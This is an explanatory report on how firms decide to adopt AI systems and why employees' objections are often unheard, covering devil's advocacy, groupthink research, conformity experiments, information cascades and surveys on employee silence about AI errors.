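# Structured dissent and devil's advocacy in corporate decisions to adopt AI

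## How firms decide to adopt AI, and what an objection must do to matter

Structured dissent is any procedure or office that a firm sets up to draw out its people's objections to a plan, or to ensure that someone hears and answers them. In devil's advocacy, the best-known form, one person is assigned to criticise the favoured plan, whatever that person believes. Other forms include exercises in which a team imagines that its plan has failed, review groups with the power to halt a project, and seats for employees on the bodies that decide. Managers, armies and regulators developed most of these for decisions unrelated to AI, such as acquisitions, war plans and loan models.

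An AI adoption decision is a choice to buy, pilot, launch, extend, restrict or withdraw an AI system, or to cut jobs because of it. Most firms that face such choices use AI rather than build it for sale. A bank, an insurer, a hospital or a newspaper buys a system from a vendor, often under strong pressure from senior management. The consultancy BCG surveyed 2,360 executives, including 640 chief executives, about their plans for 2026. Of the chief executives, 72% called themselves the main decision maker on AI, twice the share of the year before, and 94% said they would keep investing at the same level or higher even if nothing paid off within a year. Half believed their jobs depended on getting AI right. An employee who objects to a rollout may therefore be opposing a project the chief executive feels unable to drop.

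### From business case to staffing cuts

An adoption usually begins with a business case, in which the system's sponsor, an executive who wants it, estimates its cost and what it will save or earn, and asks for money. Who grants the money is less settled than BCG's figure suggests. Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026) draws on interviews with 306 senior leaders responsible for AI strategy. The chief executive has the last word on major AI investments at 40% of the firms, the head of IT at 23%, and a chief AI officer at only 4%, although about 48% of the firms have one. BCG asked chief executives about themselves, which may explain much of the gap between the two surveys.

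Executives can be unsure who makes decisions about AI. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports a poll of 116 directors, executives and senior managers by the consultancy Pearl Meyer. Only 34% of C-suite executives said it was consistently clear who makes these decisions, against 57% of the managers below them. The percentages are rough because the poll was small, but they matter because anyone with an objection needs to know who to take it to. The chief executive may also be under pressure. In BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory, but Divided* (2026), about 60% of 351 chief executives thought their board was rushing the change. Nobody at this stage has seen the system make an error, but staff know things that help in estimating how well it will work. For example, a claims handler knows how many files lack documents, and a sub-editor knows how often a quotation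 needs checking.

Next, procurement, IT, security and legal staff compare suppliers' offers, and the sponsor or a committee chooses one. The vendor generally knows more about the system's errors than the buyer can find out. In a survey of 182 hospital leaders reported by Advisory Board (2025), 80% found vendors' AI claims difficult to verify without formal governance. Banks have the same trouble because a vendor may not disclose its code, data and methods, as US regulators note in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

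Some AI systems skip this stage, so there is no meeting at which to object to them. Batchelder and Dale (2026), writing about a small hospital in Vermont, describe AI entering hospitals "through many doors", including the electronic record software that a hospital already runs. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) makes a similar point: a committee considers AI that a hospital sets out to buy, but not AI that a supplier switches on inside existing business software.

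In a pilot, a department tries the system on a limited number of cases, and the people using it see its errors directly. For example, a doctor corrects the draft of a consultation note, or an investigator finds that an insurance claim flagged as fraud was honest. (Fraud detection and customer experience are the most common uses of AI among the 87 banks and 49 insurers in Deloitte's *AI Adoption in Financial Institutions*.) The department head or the project team usually decides which errors to record and what result counts as success. Some organisations include users in the body that makes the decisions. At a large UK teaching hospital, radiologists and radiographers sit with managers and IT staff on the board that oversees imaging AI, according to *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology*.

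Banks have a more formal check, validation, in which specialists test whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. US regulators say validation generally happens before a model is first used, but they accept that an "urgent business need" may lead a bank to use the model first, with closer monitoring or limits on use to compensate. Their guidance is not binding and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also leaves out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, although the regulators still expect a bank's own risk management to cover them. This is a large omission, given that BCG's chief executives had committed more than 30% of their AI investment to agents.

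The sponsor or a steering committee then decides whether to launch. Hackensack Meridian Health, a US hospital network, says three bodies manage all its AI systems, including vendors' products. At a newspaper, product managers may make the decision while editors find the mistakes, as with the AI-generated podcasts that The Washington Post released in December 2025. Firms can then quickly extend a system to more users or tasks. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI pilot era is over for health systems* recounts how Parkview, a US health system, went from limited pilots to giving all its clinicians 18 generative AI features at once. A flaw that affected one ward then reaches all of them, and there may be fewer checks than before, since Digital Health Insights describes hospitals that vet AI before launch but rarely afterwards.

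Firms may cut staff as the last step in adopting AI, or before the system has shown any results. *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,200 executives and 1,200 employees by the AI vendor Writer, reports that 69% of companies are planning layoffs due to AI and 39% have no formal strategy for earning revenue from the tools. The chief executive and the finance chief typically decide on cuts. The remaining staff and the customers have to deal with any errors, and by then some of the people who knew the old process best have left.

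So senior people in a firm tend to have authority over AI, while those lower down know more about its errors. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), an analysis of social media posts about AI harms, employees describe managers who push AI tools as "magical black boxes" and leave staff to make them work. People who post about harms are not representative of the workforce. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) uses a broader base of evidence, comparing the traits of AI systems involved in 1,524 reported incidents with the traits that 202 workers familiar with the same tasks would have preferred. As many as 83% of the incidents stemmed from a mismatch, most often because workers wanted something precise, insightful or personal and got something basic, simple or general. Staff could therefore plausibly have warned of trouble, but the study does not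 establish that anyone in those workplaces had spotted the flaw beforehand.

### Dissent, complaint, refusal and sabotage

Dissent here means an objection to a decision, stated to someone who could act on it. Communication researchers usually define the term more broadly. Kassing (1998), in *Development and Validation of the Organizational Dissent Scale*, counts any expression of disagreement about an organisation's practices, policies or operations, and sorts it by audience. Articulated dissent is expressed to superiors who can act on it, latent dissent to colleagues, and displaced dissent to family and friends. Under the narrower definition, only articulated dissent counts, and the rest is complaint. An editor who tells a colleague over lunch that the AI summaries are bad is complaining, but the same remark to the managing editor who approves the summaries would be dissent.

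Employee voice is a related term in management research. *Investigating voice in action teams* quotes Morrison's definition, which covers "informal and discretionary" communication of ideas and concerns to people who might be able to act, with the aim of improvement. This includes suggestions that contradict nobody, and it leaves out the formal job of objecting or listening that makes dissent structured.

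Whether a criticism counts as complaint or dissent can depend on who reads it. Madsen (2020), in *Crossing hierarchies in organizations*, studied an internal discussion forum at a Danish bank with about 4,000 employees. Of the 72 posts Madsen collected, 42 led to critical discussions. In interviews, employees said they used the forum to raise problems that middle managers or support staff had ignored, because they believed senior managers were watching. The bank was known for its openness, so a similar forum might have less effect elsewhere.

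Refusing to use a tool is different from dissenting, though a worker who refuses and tells the manager why has done both. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) separates an organisation's choice to procure and deploy an AI tool from an individual's choice to consult it, and refusal concerns only the individual's choice. Refusal is common, but the people who decide on adoption may learn nothing from it. In a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand (Lichtenberg, *Most of you are rejecting AI*, 2026). In another survey, reported by Fortune (2026), 13% of workers admitted to faking AI use, and only 6% believed that their managers knew accurately how often people used the tools.

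*The brief introduction to organizational citizenship behaviors and counterproductive work behaviors* defines sabotage narrowly as the intentional destruction or damage of an organisation's assets to reduce productivity, and broadly enough to include slowing production and spreading rumours. Writer's widely repeated finding that 29% of employees sabotage their company's AI strategy rests on a still broader definition. According to *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026), it includes refusing to use AI, using unapproved AI tools, putting company data into public AI tools, tampering with performance reviews and producing poor work on purpose. Only the last two are clearly sabotage. Someone who uses an unapproved chatbot may well be enthusiastic about AI. The motives are more informative than the total. Among the self-described saboteurs, 28% cited security risks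 and 26% a badly executed AI strategy, which are objections that a firm might have wanted to hear.

### Five premises

The case for structured dissent rests on five premises about a flawed AI system:

1. Someone in the firm knows of the flaw.
2. That person says so.
3. The objection reaches a person with authority over the decision.
4. The decision changes.
5. The change is an improvement.

Some invented numbers show how the premises combine. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that someone knows of the flaw. If someone knows, the chance that they speak is 0.5; if they speak, the chance that the objection reaches a person with authority is 0.5; and if it does, the chance that the decision changes is 0.25. The flaw then leads to a changed decision with probability

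0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05,

or 5% of the time. A firm that makes it much safer to speak, and so raises the chance of speaking from 0.5 to 0.9, gets to 9%. A firm that does nothing about silence but gives objections more weight, so that the chance of a changed decision rises from 0.25 to 0.75, gets to 15%. Doing both yields 27%. Because the chances multiply, what counts is the proportion by which a measure raises one of them. A chance of 0.5 can at most double, while a chance of 0.25 can quadruple. The weakest link has the most room for improvement, though it may also be the hardest to shift.

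Few studies measure how often people raise concerns or what happens afterward, and those that do come from other settings. In a laboratory experiment in *Walking the Plank*, 28 participants had a safety concern about a research assistant testing a bench, and 12 of them (43%) raised it. The participants were strangers with no career at stake. In *The Voice Cultivation Process*, Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno followed a health-care team for 31 months and recorded 208 ideas that members put to people above them. Most were rejected at first, but 49 of the ideas that seemed to have failed were eventually implemented because colleagues kept bringing them up. Ideas for improving a team's work probably meet less resistance than an objection to the chief executive's AI project. Satterstrom, Vogus and colleagues note in *Voice is not enough* that there is also little theory about what happens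 after someone speaks up.

The health-care team's experience also shows that the arithmetic is simplified, because it assumes that people raise each objection only once. *In Case You Didn't Hear Me the First Time* (Kassing, 2009) studied 190 employees who had raised the same disagreement with a supervisor at least three times. In the invented example, one attempt by a person who speaks has a 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 chance of changing the decision. If that person makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.875³ ≈ 0.33, which raises the overall figure from 5% to about 13%.

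However, the chance that someone objects and the chance that an objection changes the decision are probably not independent. *Patterns and Potential Relationships of Organizational Silence Types Among Clinical Nurses* reviews research in which some nurses spoke up less often after repeated dismissals, while others were willing to try again once somebody had listened or given them an explanation, even if nothing could change straight away. A firm that rarely acts on objections may therefore hear fewer of them.

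None of these figures tests the assumption that changing a decision improves it. If three in five changes were improvements, the original 5% would comprise 3% of decisions that got better and 2% that got worse. Some objections will be mistaken, and giving objections more weight gives those more weight too. In *Walking the Plank*, 8 of the 40 participants who had no safety concern raised one anyway.

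### Six ways an outcome can change

"The decision changes" covers several different results, and a firm can point to some of them without having altered much.

| Outcome | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| Stopped | Drops the system before it goes live |
| Delayed | Launches the same system later |
| Narrowed | Launches it for fewer users or tasks, or with less power to act unchecked |
| Redesigned | Changes the system, or the way people work with it |
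| Reversed | Withdraws a system already in use, or restores jobs it had cut |
| Relabelled | Changes the name, the notice or the paperwork, while the system does the same things to the same people |

A real case can fit more than one row. CommonSpirit, a US network of 150 hospitals, was renegotiating a contract for an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. The vendor could not meet CommonSpirit's terms on patient data, and a 25-member committee with clinical, ethics and finance members ended the deal, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). For that vendor the outcome was a reversal, but if CommonSpirit then bought a scribe from another supplier, its adoption of AI scribes still went ahead.

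A delay helps only if the firm uses the time to find or fix the flaw. To reverse an adoption, the firm must still be able to switch the system off, and in Writer's survey 35% of respondents admitted that they could not immediately "pull the plug" on an AI agent that had gone wrong.

Relabelling is the easiest outcome to mistake for a real change. In early 2025, physicians at North Country Hospital in Vermont, a small hospital, asked whether patients had to consent to an AI scribe that would store recordings on a vendor's servers. According to a sponsored article from the American Hospital Association, the ethics committee recommended that the hospital tell patients about the scribe and obtain their consent. A notice on the waiting-room wall would have been a relabelling, because the scribe would still have recorded everyone. Asking for consent is a redesign, provided that patients who refuse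 can have a consultation without being recorded.

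## Groupthink and the pressure to agree during an AI rollout

An executive committee may approve an AI system unanimously because every member weighed it and liked it, or because some kept their doubts to themselves or never looked for a flaw. The best-known explanation for unanimous mistakes is groupthink, in which a close-knit group wants agreement so much that it stops weighing the alternatives properly. The psychologist Irving Janis, in *Groupthink*, drew the idea from US foreign policy failures, above all the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Janis studied only governments, but thought the symptoms might appear wherever small, cohesive groups make decisions, including in business.

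### Janis's theory

Janis proposed that certain conditions make a group strive for agreement, which produces symptoms of groupthink. These symptoms go with defects in how the group decides, and the defects make success less likely. According to the summary in Aldag and Fuller's *Beyond Fiasco* (1993), the group must be at least moderately cohesive, but cohesion alone is not enough. Groupthink becomes likely when the organisation also has structural faults: the group is cut off from outsiders, its leader is not impartial, it lacks a set procedure for weighing options, and its members have similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress adds to the risk, whether it comes from an outside threat with little hope of a better answer than the leader's, or from a temporary loss of confidence caused by recent failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma.

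An AI project can easily meet several of these conditions. For example, many chief executives in BCG's survey seemed to fear being dismissed if their AI project failed, and a leader with that fear may struggle to stay impartial.

Janis listed eight symptoms. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Symptom | Possible example in an AI rollout |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | The committee assumes that a firm of its size can fix anything after launch |
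| Collective rationalisation | Members explain away every error in the pilot as teething trouble |
| Belief in the group's own morality | Nobody asks what happens to customers whose claims the system wrongly rejects |
| Stereotyped view of opponents | Members dismiss critical staff as afraid of technology |
| Pressure on dissenters | The chair asks a doubtful member whether they are "on board" |
| Self-censorship | A member decides that a worry is too minor to mention |
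| Illusion of unanimity | The chair takes silence for consent |
| Self-appointed "mindguards" | The project manager keeps a bad test result from the committee |

Groupthink theory includes seven defects in the resulting decision. The group considers too few alternatives and too few of its objectives. It does not re-examine its preferred choice when new risks come up, or reconsider the options it rejected. It searches poorly for information, favours information that supports its plan, and makes no contingency plans.

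In Janis's theory of groupthink, members absorb the group's norms and suppress their critical thoughts without meaning to. He did not count deliberate silence for fear of punishment as groupthink, but some of his own evidence blurs this distinction. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, objected strongly to the Bay of Pigs plan in a memorandum but said little in the meetings. The president's brother told him not to push the matter further. Schlesinger still had doubts and knew he was holding them back, so this part of Janis's evidence looks more like employee silence, the deliberate withholding of a concern.

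To prevent groupthink, Janis made nine recommendations:

1. The leader asks every member to act as a critic, and accepts criticism in return.
2. Those who set the group its task do not state a preference at the start.
3. Several outside groups work on the same question under different leaders.
4. Members discuss the plan with trusted colleagues in their own units and report the reactions.
5. Outside experts attend meetings and challenge the core members.
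6. At least one member plays devil's advocate whenever the group evaluates alternatives.
7. If a rival is involved, the group spends a substantial block of time on warning signals and on what the rival may intend.
8. The group sometimes splits into subgroups, which meet separately and then compare their conclusions.
9. After a provisional decision, the group holds a "second-chance" meeting at which members voice their remaining doubts.

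Devil's advocacy is one item in a long list, and Janis did not test it separately from the others. He also conceded that open criticism could prolong debate in a crisis and leave people feeling rejected or angry.

### How the theory has fared in tests

Much of the early support for groupthink came from studies of decisions already known to have failed, which cannot show whether successful groups had the same traits. Aldag and Fuller describe one attempt at a comparison, in which McCauley (1989) recoded eight of Janis's historical decisions, six of which Janis blamed on groupthink. All eight groups were highly cohesive and under external threat, so neither condition can explain why only six fell into groupthink. McCauley also looked for six other conditions, which were present in 21 of 36 possible instances in the groupthink decisions (58%) and 5 of 12 in the others (42%). Leaving out the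 Watergate cover-up, where all six were present, reduces the first figure to 15 of 30 (50%), and with so few decisions, the remaining gap means little.

In a laboratory study, Flowers (1977) gave teams of students a school personnel problem and trained their leaders either to press for their own solution or to invite suggestions. Teams whose leaders invited suggestions proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Cohesion, measured by whether members already knew each other, made no such difference. Leana (1985) likewise found that student teams with directive leaders discussed fewer alternatives, and that members of less cohesive teams censored themselves more. Janis's theory predicts the opposite effect of cohesion, but the finding makes sense if people find it easier to disagree with friends. Moorhead and Montanari (1986) also linked cohesion to more dissent, among business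 students playing a management game.

One result supports Janis. Courtright (1978) told some student groups that their members were compatible and others that they probably would not like each other. Among groups instructed to cooperate and told that time was short, the supposedly compatible ones disagreed less.

Aldag and Fuller concluded that no study had tested the whole theory of groupthink and that none had produced results entirely consistent with it. They found the most support for the role of directive leadership, but pointed out that this is close to a truism, because a group whose leader blocks discussion of alternatives will almost by definition discuss few. The finding is still useful to a firm because leaders can learn to behave differently. When Flowers trained them to do so, more information entered the discussion, although nobody has shown that the same training improves a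 real decision to buy software.

Robert Baron's *So Right It's Wrong* (2005) argued that self-censorship, mistaken impressions of consensus and similar symptoms occur in all sorts of ordinary groups, even without the intense cohesion or outside threat that Janis thought necessary for groupthink. If so, these symptoms in an AI steering committee are weak evidence that its decision is unusually bad.

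The most useful parts of groupthink theory are its warning about leaders who announce their preference early and its list of decision-making defects. A firm can check the committee's minutes for these defects, for example by looking at whether the committee considered a second vendor or doing nothing, and whether it returned to the question after the pilot. Cohesion is a poor warning sign, and a firm that broke up friendly teams to prevent groupthink might get less dissent.

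### Other reasons why people agree

People can conform to a majority without any attachment to the group. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several of his assistants, posing as participants, had all given the same wrong answer. In the largest of these studies, 123 participants went along with the wrong answer about 37% of the time, although people judging alone hardly ever made a mistake. Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with 210 participants and got 33%. The rate fell to 25% when they paid people for correct answers, and was 38% when they used political statements instead of lines.

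Asch's participants made about a quarter as many errors when one other person answered correctly. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, told Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a challenger frees others to disagree even when the challenger is wrong. Nemeth also said that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the verdict almost 90% of the time. That figure probably overstates the effect of social pressure, since the side with more votes at the start often has the better evidence.

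Conformity in an AI rollout shows up as a gap between what people say publicly and what they think privately. A committee might vote 8–0 by a show of hands when an anonymous ballot would have gone 5–3. Before the discussion, the firm can hold an anonymous ballot, and a member with doubts can look for an ally.

Information cascades are harder to detect because nobody in them has to hide an opinion. People defer to earlier speakers because they treat those speakers' opinions as evidence. Suppose 25 committee members are judging an AI system that is as likely to be good as bad, and each member's private view has a two-thirds chance of being right. They speak in turn. If the first two support the system, a third member with doubts can reasonably conclude that two opinions outweigh one, and supports it too. Everyone after that is in the same position, so the committee never hears their private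 views. If the first two disagree, their opinions cancel out and the next two speak as if they were first.

The first pair to agree therefore settles the matter. A pair has a 4/9 chance of both being right and a 1/9 chance of both being wrong, so the committee ends up wrong with probability

(1/9) ÷ (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5.

If all 25 wrote down their views first and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 4% of the time. Real people behave roughly as the cascade model predicts. Anderson and Holt (1997) had students guess in turn which of two urns balls were being drawn from, and cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier guesses made one possible.

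A cascade in a firm might run through a chain of approvals, where security signs off because IT did and legal signs off because security did. An anonymous vote at the end would not expose it, because each person sincerely believes the earlier approvals mean the system is probably a good choice. The remedy is to collect each person's judgement before they hear anyone else's, and to ask what they personally checked.

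Firms can also imitate each other. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, argued that organisations facing uncertainty model themselves on others that seem successful. Copying may benefit executives even if it doesn't help the firm. Staw and Epstein (2000) studied 100 large US companies and found that those associated with popular management techniques did not perform better financially, but had better reputations and paid their chief executives more. The financial result may not apply to AI, which, unlike a management technique, can do some of the work itself. A business case that relies on competitors' announcements instead of the firm's own trials is a sign of imitation. A devil's advocate from the same committee may know no more than the other members about how those competitors have fared, so the firm needs outside evidence or a pilot of its own.

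Escalation of commitment begins once the firm has spent money. Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked people whether to spend the last tenth of a research budget on a plane when a rival was already selling a better one. When the other nine tenths had already gone into the project, 85% said yes, compared with only 17% when nothing had. In an experiment by Staw (1976), business students gave more new money to a failing division if they had chosen to fund it themselves than if somebody else had. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) found a similar pattern in real firms. They followed 132 Californian banks for nine years, and turnover among senior managers predicted larger write-offs of bad loans.

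Support for an AI project would probably be strongest among the people who started it, and the definition of success would probably shift after a disappointing pilot. To counter this, the firm can set a stop rule, a result fixed in advance that halts the project unless a named person overrides it in writing. It can also have someone other than the original sponsor decide whether to continue. Waiting for more evidence is less useful here, because the sponsor may already have enough and be explaining it away.

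### A board that follows its rivals

Suppose an insurer's board approves an AI claims system mainly because its three largest competitors have announced one. These facts alone would not meet Janis's criteria for groupthink, though critics might use the term. Aldag and Fuller quote a later book in which Janis required practically all the symptoms, as well as the antecedent conditions and the defects in decision-making. Nothing in the example shows that the directors are close-knit or that anyone suppressed a doubt. If each director would have made the same choice alone, the meeting did not cause their agreement.

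The directors may also be right. Competitors may have run trials that the insurer has not, so their choices provide some information. Being left behind can also cost more than a failed project. Suppose the system costs $10 million and, if it works, rivals who have it will take $40 million of business from an insurer that does not. The expected loss from never adopting it exceeds $10 million whenever the chance that it works is above 25%, so a board can have good reason to buy a system that it thinks will probably fail.

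The reply is that the board has a third option. Suppose a $2 million pilot would reveal for certain whether the system works, and the delay would cost $5 million in lost business if it does. The expected cost in millions is then

2 + p × (10 + 5) = 2 + 15p.

If p is 0.3, the pilot costs $6.5 million on average, against $10 million for buying at once and $12 million for never buying. Buying at once becomes the cheapest option only when p is above about 0.53. But these results depend heavily on the cost of delay. If the delay cost $20 million, a pilot would be the best choice only when p is between 0.2 and about 0.27. So the disagreement between the board and its critics is largely about how much business the firm would lose by waiting, which the board can try to estimate.

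Competitors' announcements are also weaker evidence than they look. *Positional Technology* (Keum and Wang, 2026) lists recent estimates of the share of firms that have adopted AI, which range from 18% to 69% depending on how researchers measure adoption. A rival that says it has adopted AI may only have a chatbot in one department. The three competitors may also have copied one another, in which case their announcements reflect one firm's judgement rather than three.

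The decision would start to look like groupthink if the chair had announced a preference at the start, directors with doubts had kept quiet, and nobody had suggested a pilot. Janis's remedies would then be worth trying. Otherwise, the board would probably benefit more from better information about the rivals than from more argument.

### What leaders and staff write about AI

Leaders may also agree about AI simply because it looks better from their position. Glassdoor economist Chris Martin analysed mentions of AI in the anonymous reviews that employees post about their employers on the site. Allwork.Space's *Workers Are Turning Against AI At Work, Especially Women* (2026) reports that 43% of the mentions in 2026 were positive and 53% negative. Among company leaders, 67% were positive. Among insurance claims adjusters, the most hostile occupation, 98% were negative.

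These percentages come from a crude measure. Glassdoor's *Worklife Trends 2026* (2026) counts a mention as positive if it appears under "pros" and negative if it appears under "cons". Some of the "negative" reviewers want more AI. In passages of Martin's report quoted in Merchant's *Why office workers are turning against AI* (2026), 9% of the criticisms were that the company was moving too slowly, while 20% were about fear of replacement, 14% about resentment at having to use the tools, and 13% about neglect of the core business. People also choose whether to write a review, and those with a grievance may be more likely to do so.

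Leaders and adjusters differ in many ways besides rank, so the contrast between them could reflect their industry or the kind of work they do. Keum and Wang address this by comparing senior and junior employees in the same firm, occupation and year, using a database of more than 12 million US reviews. Senior employees still wrote about AI more often and more favourably. They tended to connect it with strategy and productivity, and junior employees with skills, careers and workplace culture. Keum and Wang do not claim that rank causes the difference, but they suggest it might because senior people decide how the firm uses AI, are less likely to be replaced by it, and share in the gains whether it helps or replaces their subordinates.

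When an executive committee unanimously supports AI, much of its enthusiasm is probably sincere. Leaders praise AI even in anonymous reviews, where the chief executive cannot easily hold a doubt against them, though some may be advertising the firm to job applicants. If the enthusiasm is sincere, a secret ballot or a second-chance meeting of the same executives would change little. Including lower-level employees would add information the executives lack. One adjuster quoted by Claims Journal (2026) described often spending 15 to 20 minutes correcting AI mistakes because supervisors did not verify anything.

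Executives who sponsored an AI system have a reason to overlook its errors, and front-line staff have their own stake in how it is judged. WIRED's *You Know Who Really Hates AI* (2026) reports that Glassdoor reviews become more hostile to AI when workers sense that layoffs are coming. An adjuster who expects to lose a job to the system has a reason to dwell on its errors.

Executives also seem to overestimate how much their staff agree with them. Keum and Wang cite a BCG survey in which 76% of executives believed their employees were enthusiastic about AI, while only 31% of employees said they were. This resembles Janis's illusion of unanimity, except that most of the employees whose agreement executives assume don't take part in the decision.

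## Why employees stay silent, and what psychological safety changes

Executives may overestimate their employees' enthusiasm for AI because employees with doubts do not mention them. The term "employee silence" covers only this deliberate withholding, but employees may also say nothing because they have not noticed a flaw or think it trivial. An executive who hears no objections to an AI system cannot tell which of these reasons applies, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that the system works.

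### Four motives for silence

The most obvious reason employees stay silent is fear. For *Blowing the Whistle*, Keil (1998) interviewed 42 information systems auditors, who check an organisation's computer projects, about troubled projects. One said that telling an executive vice-president to scrap a favourite project would "probably be career suicide". Another had blown the whistle once and ended up unemployed.

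Employees often stay silent because they fear disapproval, a milder consequence than dismissal. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees, of whom 85% had at some point felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. Their most common reason was fear that others would think badly of them. A software engineer mentioned in Built In's *Why Are Employees Pushing Back on Workplace AI?* similarly expected to be labelled a Luddite for warning that AI could expose sensitive data.

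Futility is the expectation that speaking up will change nothing. One of Keil's auditors had never seen a firm stop a computer system because of an internal audit report. An employee who feels entirely safe can still expect speaking up to change nothing, and stay silent to save time.

Some people keep quiet out of loyalty. Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003) call this prosocial silence, which means withholding something to benefit colleagues or the organisation. For example, an analyst might not mention a chatbot's mistakes because a well-liked manager's promotion depends on the chatbot succeeding.

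Finally, people may assume that someone else will speak. In an experiment by Darley and Latané (1968), participants heard over an intercom what sounded like another participant having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could. In *The Voice Bystander Effect*, Hussain and colleagues (2019) similarly found that the more coworkers had the same information, the less responsible each employee felt for telling a manager. A large AI launch makes this especially likely, because hundreds of people see the same error and each can assume that somebody has already reported it.

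These motives call for different remedies. A promise not to punish anyone may help with fear, but it won't persuade an employee who thinks objecting is a waste of time. That employee needs to see that an earlier objection had some effect. If everyone is waiting for someone else to speak up, the firm can make one named person responsible for reporting errors. Loyalty is harder to address, though people may find it easier to report a fault in the software than a failure by their manager.

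### Bad news about software projects

Researchers studied silence on troubled software projects well before the current wave of AI. Those projects resemble AI rollouts in that the people doing the work can see a technical problem that the senior sponsor can't. Researchers found that employees are reluctant to pass bad news upward, which psychologists call the mum effect, and that managers often fail to act on the bad news they do receive, which Keil named the deaf effect.

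Kelly's *Inconvenient Truths of Project Status Reporting* quotes research in which software project managers wrote biased status reports 60% of the time, and the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. More than 40% of all reports were therefore too optimistic. The distortion can compound as a report moves up a hierarchy. If three managers stand between a pilot team and the executive committee, and each has a 60% chance of passing on a bad result without softening it, the committee gets the unsoftened result only about 22% of the time (0.6³).

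A firm should not assume that its staff will speak up just because an AI system's errors are serious. *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) describes an experiment that varied how much damage would follow if nobody reported a problem and how much wrongdoing the project involved. Its model explained a significant part of the differences in people's reluctance to report. However, a replication, *The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016), found weaker links. People who saw a project as riskier were not necessarily more likely to think that someone ought to report its status, and perceiving wrongdoing did not significantly increase their sense of responsibility for reporting it.

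Employees' willingness to report problems also depends on who is to blame. In a laboratory experiment described in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, Park, Im and Keil (2008) found that people can be more willing to report bad news to their own management when an outside vendor is at fault, provided the vendor can't hide the problem completely. This is encouraging for firms that buy their AI, since an employee who reports an error is criticising a supplier rather than a colleague. The advantage probably disappears if the project team blames errors on users who wrote poor prompts. Time pressure had a smaller, indirect effect, so Park and colleagues suggest that managers stress how little time remains to fix defects before delivery. In an AI project, that would mean asking for problems during the pilot and telling staff when the launch decision is due.

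Getting employees to report bad news does little good if managers ignore it. One of Keil's auditors recalled a general auditor who recommended in many reports that the firm kill a system, but senior management kept it going. Another wrote repeated reports and escalated the problem as far as possible, until the firm's managers took the auditor to lunch and said they no longer needed the auditor's services. But at one company, an audit manager who feared that a new system could crash the core business told the audit director, and the board eventually cancelled the project. The interviews cannot show how common these outcomes are, because Keil chose volunteers, asked only about 30 of them about whistle-blowing, and stopped when further interviews produced no new information.

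Later experiments examined why decision makers ignore warnings. In a role-playing experiment reported in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006), decision makers were willing to pull back from a project when they saw the bad news as relevant, and whether they did depended heavily on the messenger's credibility and gender. Lee, Cuellar and colleagues found in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project* (2014) that people ignored bad news when the messenger lacked credibility or when reporting it was not part of the messenger's job.

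These results are discouraging for front-line staff in an AI rollout. Reporting bad news about software is not usually a claims handler's job, and a handler whom the system might replace is easy to dismiss as biased. The same warning would probably get more attention from someone with a formal duty to report errors, although managers ignored some of Keil's auditors, who had such a duty. One auditor thought it helped to act as "a team player instead of a policeman". *Nudging with Descriptive Social Norms* offers some support for this. Decision makers in its experiment were less likely to ignore a warning that mentioned what other people typically do in such a situation, and mentioning this worked better when they saw the messenger as a partner rather than an opponent. An employee with doubts about an AI system might therefore mention that similar firms ran a longer pilot, if that is true.

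All these experiments used made-up projects, so the participants risked neither their careers nor a real investment. The results are therefore limited evidence of how often people keep quiet or ignore warnings in a real firm. The factors that influenced the participants probably matter at work too, but fear is likely to be stronger there.

### What employees say about reporting AI errors

Direct evidence on silence about AI comes mainly from surveys. The AI vendor Writer, cited earlier on layoffs and sabotage, also asked about harmful output. According to HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work*, 28% of employees had seen AI tools at work produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Three in ten said fear of retaliation made them feel unsafe reporting such problems internally. Yet 90% of executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns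 about AI.

Writer has a commercial interest in these results. It sells an AI platform to large companies, and its summary of the survey recommends that platform as an answer to the problems the survey describes. Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* gives the survey dates as December 17, 2025 to January 25, 2026. All 1,200 employees used AI at work in non-technical jobs, and the breakdown in Writer's *The invisible crisis in enterprise AI* (2026) implies that about half of them were managers. The employee sample therefore left out technical staff and people who refuse to use AI, and the latter may have the strongest objections.

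The two employee figures don't show how many employees both saw something harmful and were afraid to report it. That share could be anywhere from zero to 28%. Multiplying the figures gives about 8% (0.28 × 0.3 = 0.084), but this is right only if the two are unrelated. Even the exact share wouldn't show how many employees stayed silent, since some people report a problem despite being afraid, and others feel safe but don't bother.

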